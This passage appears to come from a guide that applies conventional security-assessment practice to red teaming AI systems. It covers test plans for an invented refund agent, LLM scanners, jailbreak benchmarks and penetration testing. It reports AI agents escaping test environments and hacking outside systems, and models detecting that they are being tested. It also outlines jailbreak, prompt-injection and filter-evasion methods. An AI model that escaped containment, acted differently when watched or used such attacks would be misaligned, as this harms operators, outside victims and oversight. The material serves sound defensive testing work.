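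An agent that reads email blurs the distinction between external and internal attackers. A stranger who emails it has no account or access to the internal network, but the message goes straight to a component that can query internal databases. A test plan for an AI system should therefore state where each assumed attacker starts and which of the model's inputs they can write to.

Assessors also choose between overt and covert testing. In an overt test, the technical staff know about the work and can help limit its impact. A covert test gives a better picture of everyday security because the staff aren't on alert, but it costs more, partly because testers have to slow their scans to avoid notice. Some organisations appoint a trusted third party who can tell the staff's superiors whether an alarm comes from the test or from a real attack. Covert tests usually have a set stopping point, such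 as when the next step would cause damage. Some AI models can detect that they are being tested, which is a second reason to keep a test secret.

The level of access is what testers know about the target, as distinct from the viewpoint, which is where they start and who knows about them. The guide's appendix on application security distinguishes white-box techniques, which analyse source code, from black-box techniques, which test the finished program without using the source code. Gray-box testing combines the two. White-box techniques usually find defects in custom software more cheaply than black-box techniques, but they can't detect faults in the interfaces between components or mistakes made during installation.

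AI testers use the same terms for roughly three levels of access to a model.

| Access | What the tester has | What the tester can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | An ordinary user's account | Someone with the same account could cause the failures found | Whether the model or a filter stopped the other attacks |
| Partial knowledge | Some internal details as well, such as standing instructions, tool descriptions or filter logs | Which layer failed, and which held | Whether the model would resist someone who had its parameters |
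| Full access to weights | The parameters, and the means to run and retrain the model | How the model behaves without its safeguards, and under attacks calculated from its parameters | Whether the surrounding product would stop those attacks |

Testers can use a model's weights to calculate how small changes to an input would affect the probability of a forbidden output, even though they can't read the weights as they read source code. These calculations make the search for failures more efficient than trial and error. Testers can also retrain a copy so that it stops refusing requests, which shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

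The right level of access for a test depends on what access real attackers would have. If a company offers a model only as an online service, an attack that needs the weights may overstate the danger from ordinary users, though it shows what someone who stole the weights could do. If anyone can download the model, it is realistic to assume that attackers have full access. A query-only test that finds nothing shows only that these testers, with this account and this many attempts, did not find a failure.

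Scope limits what testers can conclude as much as access does. For example, a shop might have an AI customer-service agent that reads email and can issue refunds. If only the model is in scope, testers can find out whether a message gets it to order an improper refund, but not whether the payment software would reject the order. If only the surrounding software is in scope, they may confirm that the payment service accepts orders only from the agent, but they would miss an attacker who gets the agent to place an improper order, because the order would arrive with valid credentials.

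### Choosing the assessors

Scarfone and colleagues prefer assessors with operational experience to those with only classroom or laboratory training, because an unskilled tester can damage the systems being tested. They also warn against having the same person carry out a formal assessment and deal with its findings. Some of the Chinese red teams that Ren and colleagues studied worked this way. If the target is unusual, such as an industrial control system, the team may need a specialist in it, who should help plan the test.

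Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) applies the same principle in its guide to red teaming, which includes an AI system expert among the participants. The guide also gives a role to the manager responsible for developing and providing the target system, and treats red teaming before and after release separately.

Outside assessors offer independence and skills that the organisation may lack, but they also bring risk because they gain access to its systems and learn its weaknesses. NIST SP 800-115 recommends that the organisation vet them, have them sign any necessary nondisclosure agreements and ask them to accept some liability for damage. Each assessor should have a separate account, which the organisation can monitor and close when the test ends. For AI testing, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation known for its guidance on software security,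 also publishes criteria that buyers can use to choose providers and tools.

### The assessment plan and the rules of engagement

The assessment plan gives the testers their limits and protects them from a later complaint that they exceeded their authority. It answers five questions:

- What is the scope of the assessment?
- Who may carry it out?
- What are the logistics?
- How should the assessors handle sensitive data?
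- What should happen if there is an incident?

The scope identifies the systems that assessors may test. It also includes an exclusion list of systems they may not test, such as a payroll database that the organisation can't risk disrupting. The plan also lists permitted and prohibited activities. If it permits password cracking, for example, it should specify how the assessors will obtain the passwords.

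Testers usually need written consent from any other company that owns part of the network, and the same applies to computers that several organisations share. Tests of most AI products need this consent, because the seller often rents the model from a supplier that serves thousands of other customers on the same machines. Scarfone and colleagues warn that tests over a third party's network may look malicious to its security staff and break its policies. A model supplier may mistake testers for criminals and suspend their accounts partway through the test. Conventional test plans list the testers' internet addresses so that administrators can recognise them, and an AI test plan can list their account identifiers for the same purpose.

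The test plan should define what counts as an incident, name the people to call, and say whether testing stops and who can restart it. NIST SP 800-115 considers two possible causes, which are that the assessors may have broken something or that a real intruder may have appeared during the test. It recommends stopping until someone has dealt with the incident, though in many cases the organisation suspends testing only on the systems involved.

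Lawyers should always help plan intrusive tests. They review the plan, add clauses that limit liability, and consider the privacy of employees and outsiders whose data the testers may capture. An AI test also requires deciding what the testers may lawfully make the model produce, since creating or keeping some material is a crime whatever the purpose. Researchers who test a product uninvited have no signed plan, so they depend on whatever legal protection exists for unsolicited research.

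Some organisations use rules of engagement instead of a plan, or alongside one. The rules contain the same information but also authorise acts that the organisation's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a server. The template in Appendix B of SP 800-115 covers the five questions and adds sections for assumptions, the risks of the test and the steps that reduce them, a schedule of meetings and reports, and what happens to any files the testers leave behind. At a minimum, the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management sign the rules.

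### A plan for the refund agent

The shop's plan could fit on a page. In this invented example, "(AI)" marks entries that a conventional plan would not need. The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to the model.

| Question | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Target | A copy of the agent on a test network, with an invented mailbox and a simulated payment service |
| | Model version (AI) | The supplier's exact version identifier, with the same settings as the live product |
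| | System prompt (AI) | The current live version, with no changes during the test |
| | Tools (AI) | Read mail, send replies, look up orders, issue refunds of up to £100 without staff approval |
| | Viewpoint | First a stranger who can only send email, then a customer with an order; testers see the system prompt only after both |
| | Exclusion list | Live payments, real customers' mail, the shop's other systems, the supplier's own servers |
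| Who | Testers | Two named security testers and a named specialist in payment fraud, none of whom built the agent |
| | Consent | Signatures from the team leader and the shop's senior management; written consent from the model supplier and the test network's host |
| Logistics | Time and place | Two weeks in working hours, from listed addresses and accounts |
| | Number of attempts (AI) | Six attack goals with 50 attempts at each, every attempt starting from a reset mailbox |
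| | Judge (AI) | For refunds, the simulated payment log; for replies, two people who apply a written policy separately, and a third if they disagree |
| Data | Storage | Encrypted transcripts, deleted after 90 days; no use by the supplier for training |
| | Forbidden content (AI) | No sexual material involving children, no real people's data, no working malicious software |
| Incidents | Definition | A real payment, a message that leaves the test network or contact with an unlisted system |
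| | Unprompted action (AI) | A significant action outside the agent's task that neither the shop nor a tester directed |
| | Response | Stop the agent, cancel its credentials, telephone the head of security, who alone can authorise a restart |

The plan has to state the number of attempts, because a team that keeps trying will probably find more failures. Fixing the total at 300 prevents the testers from stopping as soon as the result suits them. The plan also has to name the judge, so that nobody can improve the result by switching to a more lenient one afterwards.

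The payment log records each refund, but someone still has to decide which refunds are improper. If the shop's staff sometimes refund a late return as a goodwill gesture, the plan must specify whether the agent may do so too. Otherwise, the judge won't be able to tell a successful attack from a permitted goodwill refund. The simulated payment service has to apply the same checks as the real one, or the test will count refunds that the shop would never have paid.

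If the shop's supplier won't guarantee to keep the model unchanged for two weeks, the testers can record the time of each attempt and repeat some of the first day's attempts on the last day. A clear difference between the two sets of results would suggest that the target changed during the test.

### OWASP's eight phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), dated 20 October, sets out an eight-phase method for red teaming generative AI models, applications and agents. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when a draft was open for public comment. The phases correspond fairly closely to the three in SP 800-115.

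| SP 800-115 | OWASP manual | Work in the OWASP phase |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planning and scoping | Set objectives, assemble the team, agree the rules of engagement |
| Execution | Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Gather information about the target's design and defences |
| | Surface mapping | Chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system |
| | Exploitation | Carry out attacks, grouped by the kind of harm |
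| | Persistence and escalation | See whether an attack outlasts one conversation or gains forbidden powers |
| | Post-exploitation and impact | Establish what data leaked, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is |
| Post-execution | Evaluation and reporting | Score the results and report them to each audience |
| | Post-engagement and remediation | Turn successful attacks into detection rules and repeatable tests |

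The manual covers much of the pre-engagement work and scanning that Sinha and colleagues found missing from papers on AI red teaming. Its fifth phase is particularly useful for agents because an attacker who corrupts an agent's memory may influence what it does for the next user, whereas an ordinary chatbot conversation ends when the user closes it.

Two of the manual's phases are hard to match to SP 800-115. During surface mapping, testers mark known threats on a map of the system to produce a concrete test plan, but in SP 800-115 the client has already approved the plan by then. A team that uses both documents could get approval for the scope and limits first, and for the list of attacks once the map is ready. The manual also puts its scoring measures in the seventh phase, after the attacks. As the refund agent shows, the client needs to agree before the first attempt on how to count successes.

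### When the agent leaves the test environment

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a related event, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

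SP 800-115 has no rule for such a case. An exclusion list doesn't help much, because it works for people who read it and intend to obey it, and no planner could list every computer on the internet that an agent should leave alone.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) fills this gap for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that the practices are especially relevant to models that are not yet released or have reduced safeguards. Testers often work with exactly these models. There are ten practices, all voluntary, in five stages:

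- Prepare: build technical controls, and get staff and procedures ready.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitoring itself.
- Respond: collect and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.
- Report: coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

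The technical controls replace the exclusion list with a strict list of permitted network addresses. Where possible, an agent should reach only these addresses, through a gateway that the operator monitors. It should have only the access its task requires and run on infrastructure that the operator discards after a single use. The operator should also block channels through which the agent could copy its own weights, and be able to stop it quickly.

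The rules of engagement can also cover the AI agents under test. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents instructions that state the scope of the task and any restrictions. They also tell operators to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, so the instructions can't be the only safeguard. Before relying on the containment, operators should have both people and AI systems attack it. They should use AI for this only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems, because the agent testing the containment might escape it.

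The practices address control incidents, which are incidents that nobody directed the agent to cause. A break-in that results from a prompt injection therefore isn't primarily a control incident. Testers may not know at first whether an attacker was involved, so it makes sense for a plan to require the same immediate shutdown either way. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but doesn't become one. A test plan can require testers to report near-misses too, because they may reveal a weak barrier before anything gets past it.

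OpenAI's changes after its pause are similar. Its frontier training now has no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Software can send many requests in 35 seconds, so the network barrier must still be the main protection.

Outsiders whose systems an agent enters during a test never agreed to be tested. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices NIST published leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices include a channel for outsiders to report incidents and coordination with affected parties, but they are voluntary, so an outsider can't compel a developer to follow them. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests that companies make their own preparations. Its readiness checklist covers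 whether their incident plans address a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what they would owe their own customers.

The legal position is also unsettled. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the EU's AI Act. This uncertainty is a reason to involve lawyers before running a test of a capable agent.

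### Terms for outside assessors

A company that commissions a conventional penetration test usually wants the results for its own use. Outside assessments of the most capable AI models also serve the public, which can't inspect the models or the developer's internal evidence. The assessors depend on the developer for access, so the terms of that access affect how much the public can rely on their published conclusions.

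In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

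This is much closer access than METR had for its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The evidence for that review included five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In SP 800-115's terms, METR relied on examination and interviews, and Anthropic chose much of what METR saw.

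Better access for the assessor did not let readers see all the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks after the announcement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, but outsiders can't see the missing passages to check whether it applies.

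In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know which conclusions they have to take on trust, but they can't judge METR's interpretation of the hidden evidence for themselves. This matters because METR found that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

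OpenAI followed in mid-November with a larger group. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The two developers therefore reserve similar powers over the text. Using several assessors makes OpenAI less dependent on one team's judgement, but an important question may fall outside all of the agreed scopes. A delay can also matter as much as a redaction if the assessment appears after the model's release.

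Access alone does not make an assessment useful. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. Tests are hard to repeat when one company holds the evidence and few outsiders can see it. An organisation that commissions a similar assessment can at least specify in the rules of engagement what the developer may remove from the report, how long it may delay publication, and whether the assessors must mark every removal and say which findings depend on the removed material.

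## Reviewing documents and running automated scans

Once the parties have signed the rules of engagement, assessors usually start with reviews and automated scans, which are less likely than attacks to break anything. Scarfone and colleagues point out that reviews also make later tests more efficient. For instance, if a password policy requires at least twelve characters, assessors can set a password-cracking tool to skip anything shorter.

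### Documents and logs

In a documentation review, assessors check whether policies, system designs, operating procedures and incident plans are complete and up to date. They often find security procedures for an operating system no longer in use, or none for its replacement. The review can't show whether staff follow the procedures or whether the protections work.

For an AI system, Harguess and Ward begin with an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the data sources, training datasets, models (with their versions and training settings), places where the models run and applications that use them. It may show that a model depends on a software library with a known flaw, or that some training data came from a third party nobody had checked. Assessors also read the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. The shop with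 the refund agent rents its model from a supplier, so it could fill in most of the inventory but not the entry for training data. If the supplier won't provide that entry, the assessors should record the gap as a finding.

Testers review logs to check that the organisation records what its policy requires and to look for signs of trouble. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of an intrusion sensor behind a firewall. If the sensor's log includes traffic that the firewall should have blocked, the firewall is misconfigured.

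Assessors need two logs to make similar comparisons for an agent. One holds all the text that went into and came out of the model. The other lists each tool call that the surrounding program carried out. If the tool log shows a refund that no customer requested, a prompt injection may have caused it. Assessors can also catch the agent telling customers about refunds it never made. But logs cover only past events that somebody decided to record. A log with no signs of an attack may mean that nobody has attacked the agent yet, or that the program keeps the agent's replies but discards the emails it read.

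### Rules, settings and permissions

Assessors reviewing a firewall's rules check whether the organisation still needs each rule, whether any rule opens more addresses or ports than necessary, and whether specific rules come before general ones. In a configuration review, they compare a computer's settings with a checklist, looking for unnecessary services, weak password settings or faulty backups. Automated tools do this faster and more consistently than people, although some settings still need a manual check. Both kinds of review can miss flaws in the software that applies the rules.

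Tool permissions are the part of an AI system most like firewall rules, because ordinary software enforces them. If the payment service rejects refunds above £100 that staff haven't approved, no email can override that limit, however it is worded. Assessors can therefore review tool permissions as they would firewall rules, for example by asking whether the agent still needs access to old orders. Harguess and Ward add several similar checks, including whether the developers have switched off debugging interfaces that expose the model's internals, whether the model's management console requires a login, and who has permission to retrain the model.

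The system prompt also reads like a set of rules, but a model doesn't apply it as reliably as a firewall applies its rules. A reviewer may find contradictory instructions or a password in it, but can't tell from the text whether the model will obey the prompt under attack. Srivastava and colleagues cite research that tests models for "security steerability", meaning how well a model keeps to the rules in its system prompt when someone tries to make it break them.

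An assessor can review a list of banned words by reading it, but many filters are themselves trained models, no more readable than the model they protect. Srivastava and colleagues describe a study in which changes such as invisible characters and look-alike letters got attacks past widely used filters, in some cases every time. An assessor would have been unlikely to predict this from the filters' documentation.

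### What a matching checksum proves

A file integrity checker computes a checksum, a short number that depends on a file's entire contents, for each protected file and later computes it again. If the two checksums differ, the file has changed. The reference checksums have to be computed while the system is secure, and the organisation should keep them offline so that an intruder can't replace them along with the file. Legitimate updates also change files, so someone has to refresh the reference checksums after every patch.

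Harguess and Ward apply this check to AI by asking whether the organisation hashes or signs its model files. A hash is a checksum that is hard to forge, and a digital signature also identifies who issued the file. A matching checksum shows that a model file hasn't changed since someone recorded the checksum, but it is not evidence of how the model behaves. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the developer's published checksum is for the poisoned model, and every exact copy will match it.

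The check is still worth making because it reveals a swapped or altered file. This is especially important because some model file formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. The check also helps testers decide whether earlier results still apply. For this purpose, the organisation should also record checksums for the system prompt, filter rules and tool definitions, because a one-line change to any of them can alter the agent's behaviour. The shop can do this for its own files, but the model file is on the supplier's computers, so the shop has to trust the version identifier.

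### Scanning a network for known flaws

Assessors can find the machines on a network passively, by listening to its traffic, or actively, by sending packets and studying the replies. Passive listening takes longer and misses machines that send no traffic. Active scans miss machines that are off or behind a firewall, and they can crash old systems. A port scanner then lists the services on each machine. It can often identify the program and version behind a service, since many programs include both in an opening message called a banner. Administrators can alter banners to mislead attackers, but this also misleads assessors.

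Discovery may find a model server that a department set up without telling anyone. AI services that run on a supplier's computers are harder to find. An assessor listening to the network may see traffic to the supplier's address, but encryption hides what staff send there.

A vulnerability scanner also compares what it finds with a database of known flaws, looking for signatures such as a version number or a pattern of responses that identifies a flaw. This works well for outdated software, missing patches and faulty settings. However, Scarfone and colleagues warn that these scanners typically have high rates of both false positives (reports of flaws that don't exist) and false negatives (missed flaws). A scanner can't match a flaw that isn't in its database, so assessors should update the database before every scan. They commonly run several scanners and compare the results, which an expert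 still has to interpret.

Scanners also assess each flaw in isolation. Suppose one page of a website reveals staff usernames, and the login page doesn't limit failed attempts. A scanner may rate each flaw as low risk, but an attacker who combines them can guess passwords for known accounts until one works. Scarfone and colleagues consider penetration testing more reliable for judging flaws in combination.

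Severity ratings from different scanners are hard to compare because each vendor may define its own scale. One scanner may use low, medium and high, while another has five levels from informational to critical. The rating may also be wrong for the organisation. A scanner might rate a file server as a moderate risk because the server can send passwords unencrypted, even if it is open to the public and uses no passwords. Assessors should therefore set the risk level themselves.

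The shop needs this kind of scan on the server that runs its agent, to find problems such as an outdated library or an exposed database.

### Scanners for language models

Other automated tools test the model itself. Two of the best-known are garak, which is associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, and Microsoft's PyRIT. Both are open source, and both send inputs to a target and use a detector to check whether each attack succeeded. In garak, "probes" supply the prompts, "buffs" alter them before they are sent, "generators" connect to the model, and "detectors" check the replies. *garak* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, presents it as a way for security staff with no background in machine learning to assess a model quickly.

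PyRIT has similar parts under different names. Its users choose prompts from datasets, alter them with "converters", send them to a target and rate the replies with "scorers". *PyRIT* (2024) explains that an "orchestrator" combines these parts into an attack. An attack can simply convert a list of prompts and send them, or it can use several models to refine the attack over a whole conversation, which is a form of adaptive testing.

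PyRIT is therefore more of a toolkit than a ready-made scan. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that PyRIT's operators must know which attacks suit a target and how to configure and combine the converters. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), PyRIT let Microsoft's red team move from fully manual probing to work supported by automation. Testing at scale also helped the team estimate how likely a failure was.

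These tools have no common severity scale either. Most scans mainly produce a success rate for each kind of attack, while PyRIT's scorers can instead give a true-or-false result, a category, or a rating on a scale such as 1 to 100. None of these results measures how much harm a successful attack would do to the organisation. An organisation may be able to tolerate a 2 per cent success rate for attacks that produce rude replies, but the same rate may be ruinous for attacks that obtain improper refunds.

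### How far the scanners agree

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares four tools, each run against four language models, using about 5,000 prompts. Besides garak and PyRIT, it covers Giskard, which adapts its attacks to a description of the product, and Meta's CyberSecEval, which concentrates on insecure or malicious code. The results show how much can depend on the choice of tool, but not which tool is best today, because the tools have changed since 2024. The table gives the percentage of jailbreak attempts that each tool counted as successful, rounded to whole numbers.

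| Tool | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73 | 39 | 59 | 55 |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51 | 45 | 47 | 49 |
| Giskard | 90 | 57 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8 | 7 | 30 | 9 |

GPT-4o looks easy to jailbreak in the first two rows and fairly resistant in the other two. The weakest model also varies by tool. It is Mistral Small in PyRIT's results and Command R in the rest.

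Brokman and colleagues also labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand to check the detectors. The worst result was a 37 per cent error rate in detecting successful attacks, for one group of garak's tests. One tool counted a response as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the model had used the word while agreeing to comply. But detector errors probably don't explain most of the disagreement in the table. For GPT-4o, the researchers put the margin of error at about 17 percentage points for garak and 3 for Giskard, but the two tools' success rates are 47 points apart, so much of the gap must come from the prompts.

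A later experiment isolated the effect of the detectors by keeping the prompts and responses fixed. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They evaluated each response with both a language model and garak's default detectors, most of which look for fixed words or patterns. The two methods disagreed on more than 5 per cent of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six categories. The researchers estimate that the choice of detector could raise or lower a reported success rate by as much as 33 percentage points.

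They then used another language model as a referee. In the 22 disputed categories, it agreed with the default detectors on 72 per cent of responses and with the first language model on 89 per cent. In one category, the default detector matched the referee only 2 per cent of the time. Random guessing would match about half the time, so this detector was probably using a different criterion for success rather than making occasional mistakes.

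These figures measure agreement with the referee, which can be wrong. The referee matched human labels on 93 per cent of 200 sampled responses, but one of the researchers did the labelling. The default detectors also did better than the language model in four of the disputed categories, so replacing them all isn't the best policy. Doing so would have added about $5 to a scan that cost just under $15, which most organisations could afford. Anyone who uses such a scanner should at least read samples of the responses it counted as successes and of those it counted as failures, much as an expert checks the output of a network scan.

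### From HarmBench to AILuminate

A scanner may use a static test set, which is a fixed list of prompts that testers run unchanged against every model. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, were the standard early examples of such sets for jailbreaks. The survey *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) describes HarmBench as a set of harmful behaviours with a procedure for evaluating results. JailbreakBench offered 100 harmful requests, drawn partly from earlier sets, because researchers had been reporting success rates that nobody could compare or reproduce. Both sets are public and old by the standards of the field, so they are now more useful for understanding earlier research than for judging a new model.

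Later prompt sets are larger, and their maintainers keep parts of them secret. The most established is AILuminate, from the nonprofit industry consortium MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to specialised advice on health, law, finance and elections. It has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 official prompts for grading, each split evenly across the categories. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set, supplies the rest on request and keeps the official set confidential.

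Each test consists of one prompt and one response. Half of the imagined users ask for harmful material outright, and the other half know a few simple excuses, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None is an expert attacker who adapts the attack to the model's answers. Several language models jointly judge each response against a written standard, and the system receives one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. The standard is narrow in some categories. For example, a response that gives medical advice passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct.

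The grades are coarse and partly relative to a reference system. The grade boundaries on the chart accompanying MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* are 0.1, 7.7, 23.1 and 46.3 per cent, and lower scores are better. Two systems scoring 8 and 23 per cent would therefore receive the same grade. This early benchmark added known jailbreak techniques to AILuminate's prompts and ran them against 39 systems. Under attack, 35 dropped at least one grade, and none scored above Good, the middle grade.

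Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report the first complete version of the benchmark in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They gave eight models with downloadable weights 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards, first unchanged and then altered by jailbreak techniques. The "resilience gap" is the share of acceptable responses to the unchanged prompts minus the share under attack. Across all the models, these shares were 88.92 and 81.35 per cent, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

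The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, well above that average. If every model counts equally, the mean for the five larger ones must be close to zero, and three of them produced fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have been robust, but they may also have failed to understand the altered prompts, or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend measuring capability as well, since a model that does nothing also produces no unsafe responses. Eight models are too few to show that size caused the difference.

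The AILuminate family now includes tests in French and Chinese and some that use images. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, it has covered 109 models, and work on agents is under way. The published jailbreak benchmark does not yet test agents or multi-turn conversations, so the shop would learn little about its refund agent from a good result.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes automated tests by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. In July 2026, FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models, using software that combines the building blocks of known jailbreaks in many ways. It then estimated what an attacker with the same software would spend to find one jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. The estimate was under $300 for Grok 4.5 and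 Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000. It calls the results a floor because it tested only known types of attack and assumed a low-effort attacker.

### Is a test set like a signature database?

A static test set resembles a scanner's signature database. It collects attacks or requests that have caused trouble before, software can run through it quickly, and each failure gives the developer something to investigate. It is well suited to checking that old failures have not returned after an update. It also has a scanner's blind spots, because it contains only what somebody thought to include and tests each item separately. For example, a model that relies on emails slightly too readily and a payment service that is slightly too permissive may each pass, even though together they let a stranger collect refunds.

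The resemblance ends when developers respond to the list. If someone publishes a signature for a flaw in a web server, owners can install the patch, and later scans will correctly report that the flaw is gone. But a developer who trains a model on a published test set may teach it to refuse those particular requests without making it much harder to attack in other ways, so its higher score is weaker evidence that it is secure. A server owner could also mislead a scanner by editing the banner to show a patched version, but that would usually be deliberate, whereas a public test set can enter a model's training data without anyone intending it.

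Some developers of safeguards openly train on test sets. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) built training data from HarmBench by disguising its harmful requests and selecting cases where a model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. The paper rightly reported results on other test sets. A later HarmBench run on the same models would partly measure how well the training had worked on familiar requests.

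Safety filters can perform much worse on unfamiliar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters on prompts from public sets and on 145 newly written ones. The filter with the best overall score classified 91.0 per cent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 per cent of the new ones. Another filter's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some filters were trained on the public prompts. But many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, so they may have been harder. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and it tested only the filters, not the chat models behind them.

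A model that has never seen a test can also pass it by reacting to wording. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that HarmBench and the earlier AdvBench contain an unusual number of openly alarming phrases, such as a request for help to "commit identity theft". Even unskilled criminals rarely state their intent so openly. A model that has learned to refuse alarming words will do well on such a test but may still help someone who describes the same crime in neutral terms. It may also refuse harmless questions that contain those words, a fault that *The Scales of Justitia* calls exaggerated safety. Some newer test sets therefore include safe requests that look dangerous, so that a model can't earn a good score by refusing everything suspicious.

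Keeping a test set secret protects it from being used in training, but makes the results harder to check. Outsiders can't judge whether AILuminate's official prompts are realistic, and Maple and colleagues share their attack prompts only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Prompts also become less secret with use, because anyone who tests a model on its supplier's computers has to send the supplier the prompts. MLCommons therefore holds some prompts in reserve. It can rotate them into the official set and look for signs that a system does worse on prompts that are new to it.

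## Attacking the system: human testers and adaptive tools

A penetration tester tries to exploit the possible flaws that a vulnerability scanner reports, to find out whether they are real. Scarfone and colleagues consider this the riskiest part of an assessment because an attack that proves a flaw exists can also damage the system. The equivalent step for a language model is moving from a static test set to adaptive testing, in which the tester reads each response and adjusts the next attempt.

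### How a penetration test proceeds

In the discovery stage, testers first gather information about the target. Besides scanning for machines and services, they may look up who registered its internet addresses, collect employees' names from its web servers, or walk round the building looking for passwords on scraps of paper. They then check what they have found against databases of known flaws, as a scanner does, and also draw on their own knowledge, which sometimes reveals new or obscure flaws that scanners miss.

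In the attack stage, the testers try to exploit the suspected flaws. A successful exploit confirms that a flaw exists, and the testers then work out which safeguards would reduce the danger. If an exploit fails, they try another flaw. Many exploits give only part of what an attacker wants, such as an ordinary user's account. The testers may then look for a way to raise that account's privileges, install their own tools on the machine and use it to attack other machines they couldn't reach before.

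Most of the flaws that testers exploit are of well-known types, such as insecure default settings, faults in the core of the operating system, files that too many people can change, and programs that don't check their input, which allows SQL injection. The servers behind an AI product can have all of these flaws.

Unlike a scan, a penetration test also shows how skilled an attacker would have to be, and whether the organisation's staff notice the attack and respond properly. Scarfone and colleagues recommend scenarios that reproduce both the most likely attacks and the most damaging ones, including sabotage by a malicious administrator. For the shop with the refund agent, the most likely attack may be a customer inventing a complaint, and the most damaging may be an employee editing the system prompt.

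Most penetration tests look for combinations of flaws, and AI products add new combinations to try. In July 2025, a team from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two conventional software flaws that at first looked useless because the product's other protections blocked them. Testers who looked only at the software might have dismissed these flaws, but the team combined them with agent hijacking, a prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The combined attack worked about half the time. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within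 one business day.

A penetration tester who gains the ability to delete a customer database can stop there and report the access. Stopping before the damage is harder when testing an AI agent, because the agent takes the harmful action as soon as the attack works. The test environment therefore has to keep that action from causing real damage, as the shop's simulated payment service does.

Experienced testers can reduce the risk of damage but not eliminate it, and their work takes a lot of skilled labour. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that an annual penetration test may be enough if the organisation regularly runs cheaper scans between tests.

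### Tricking people and persuading models

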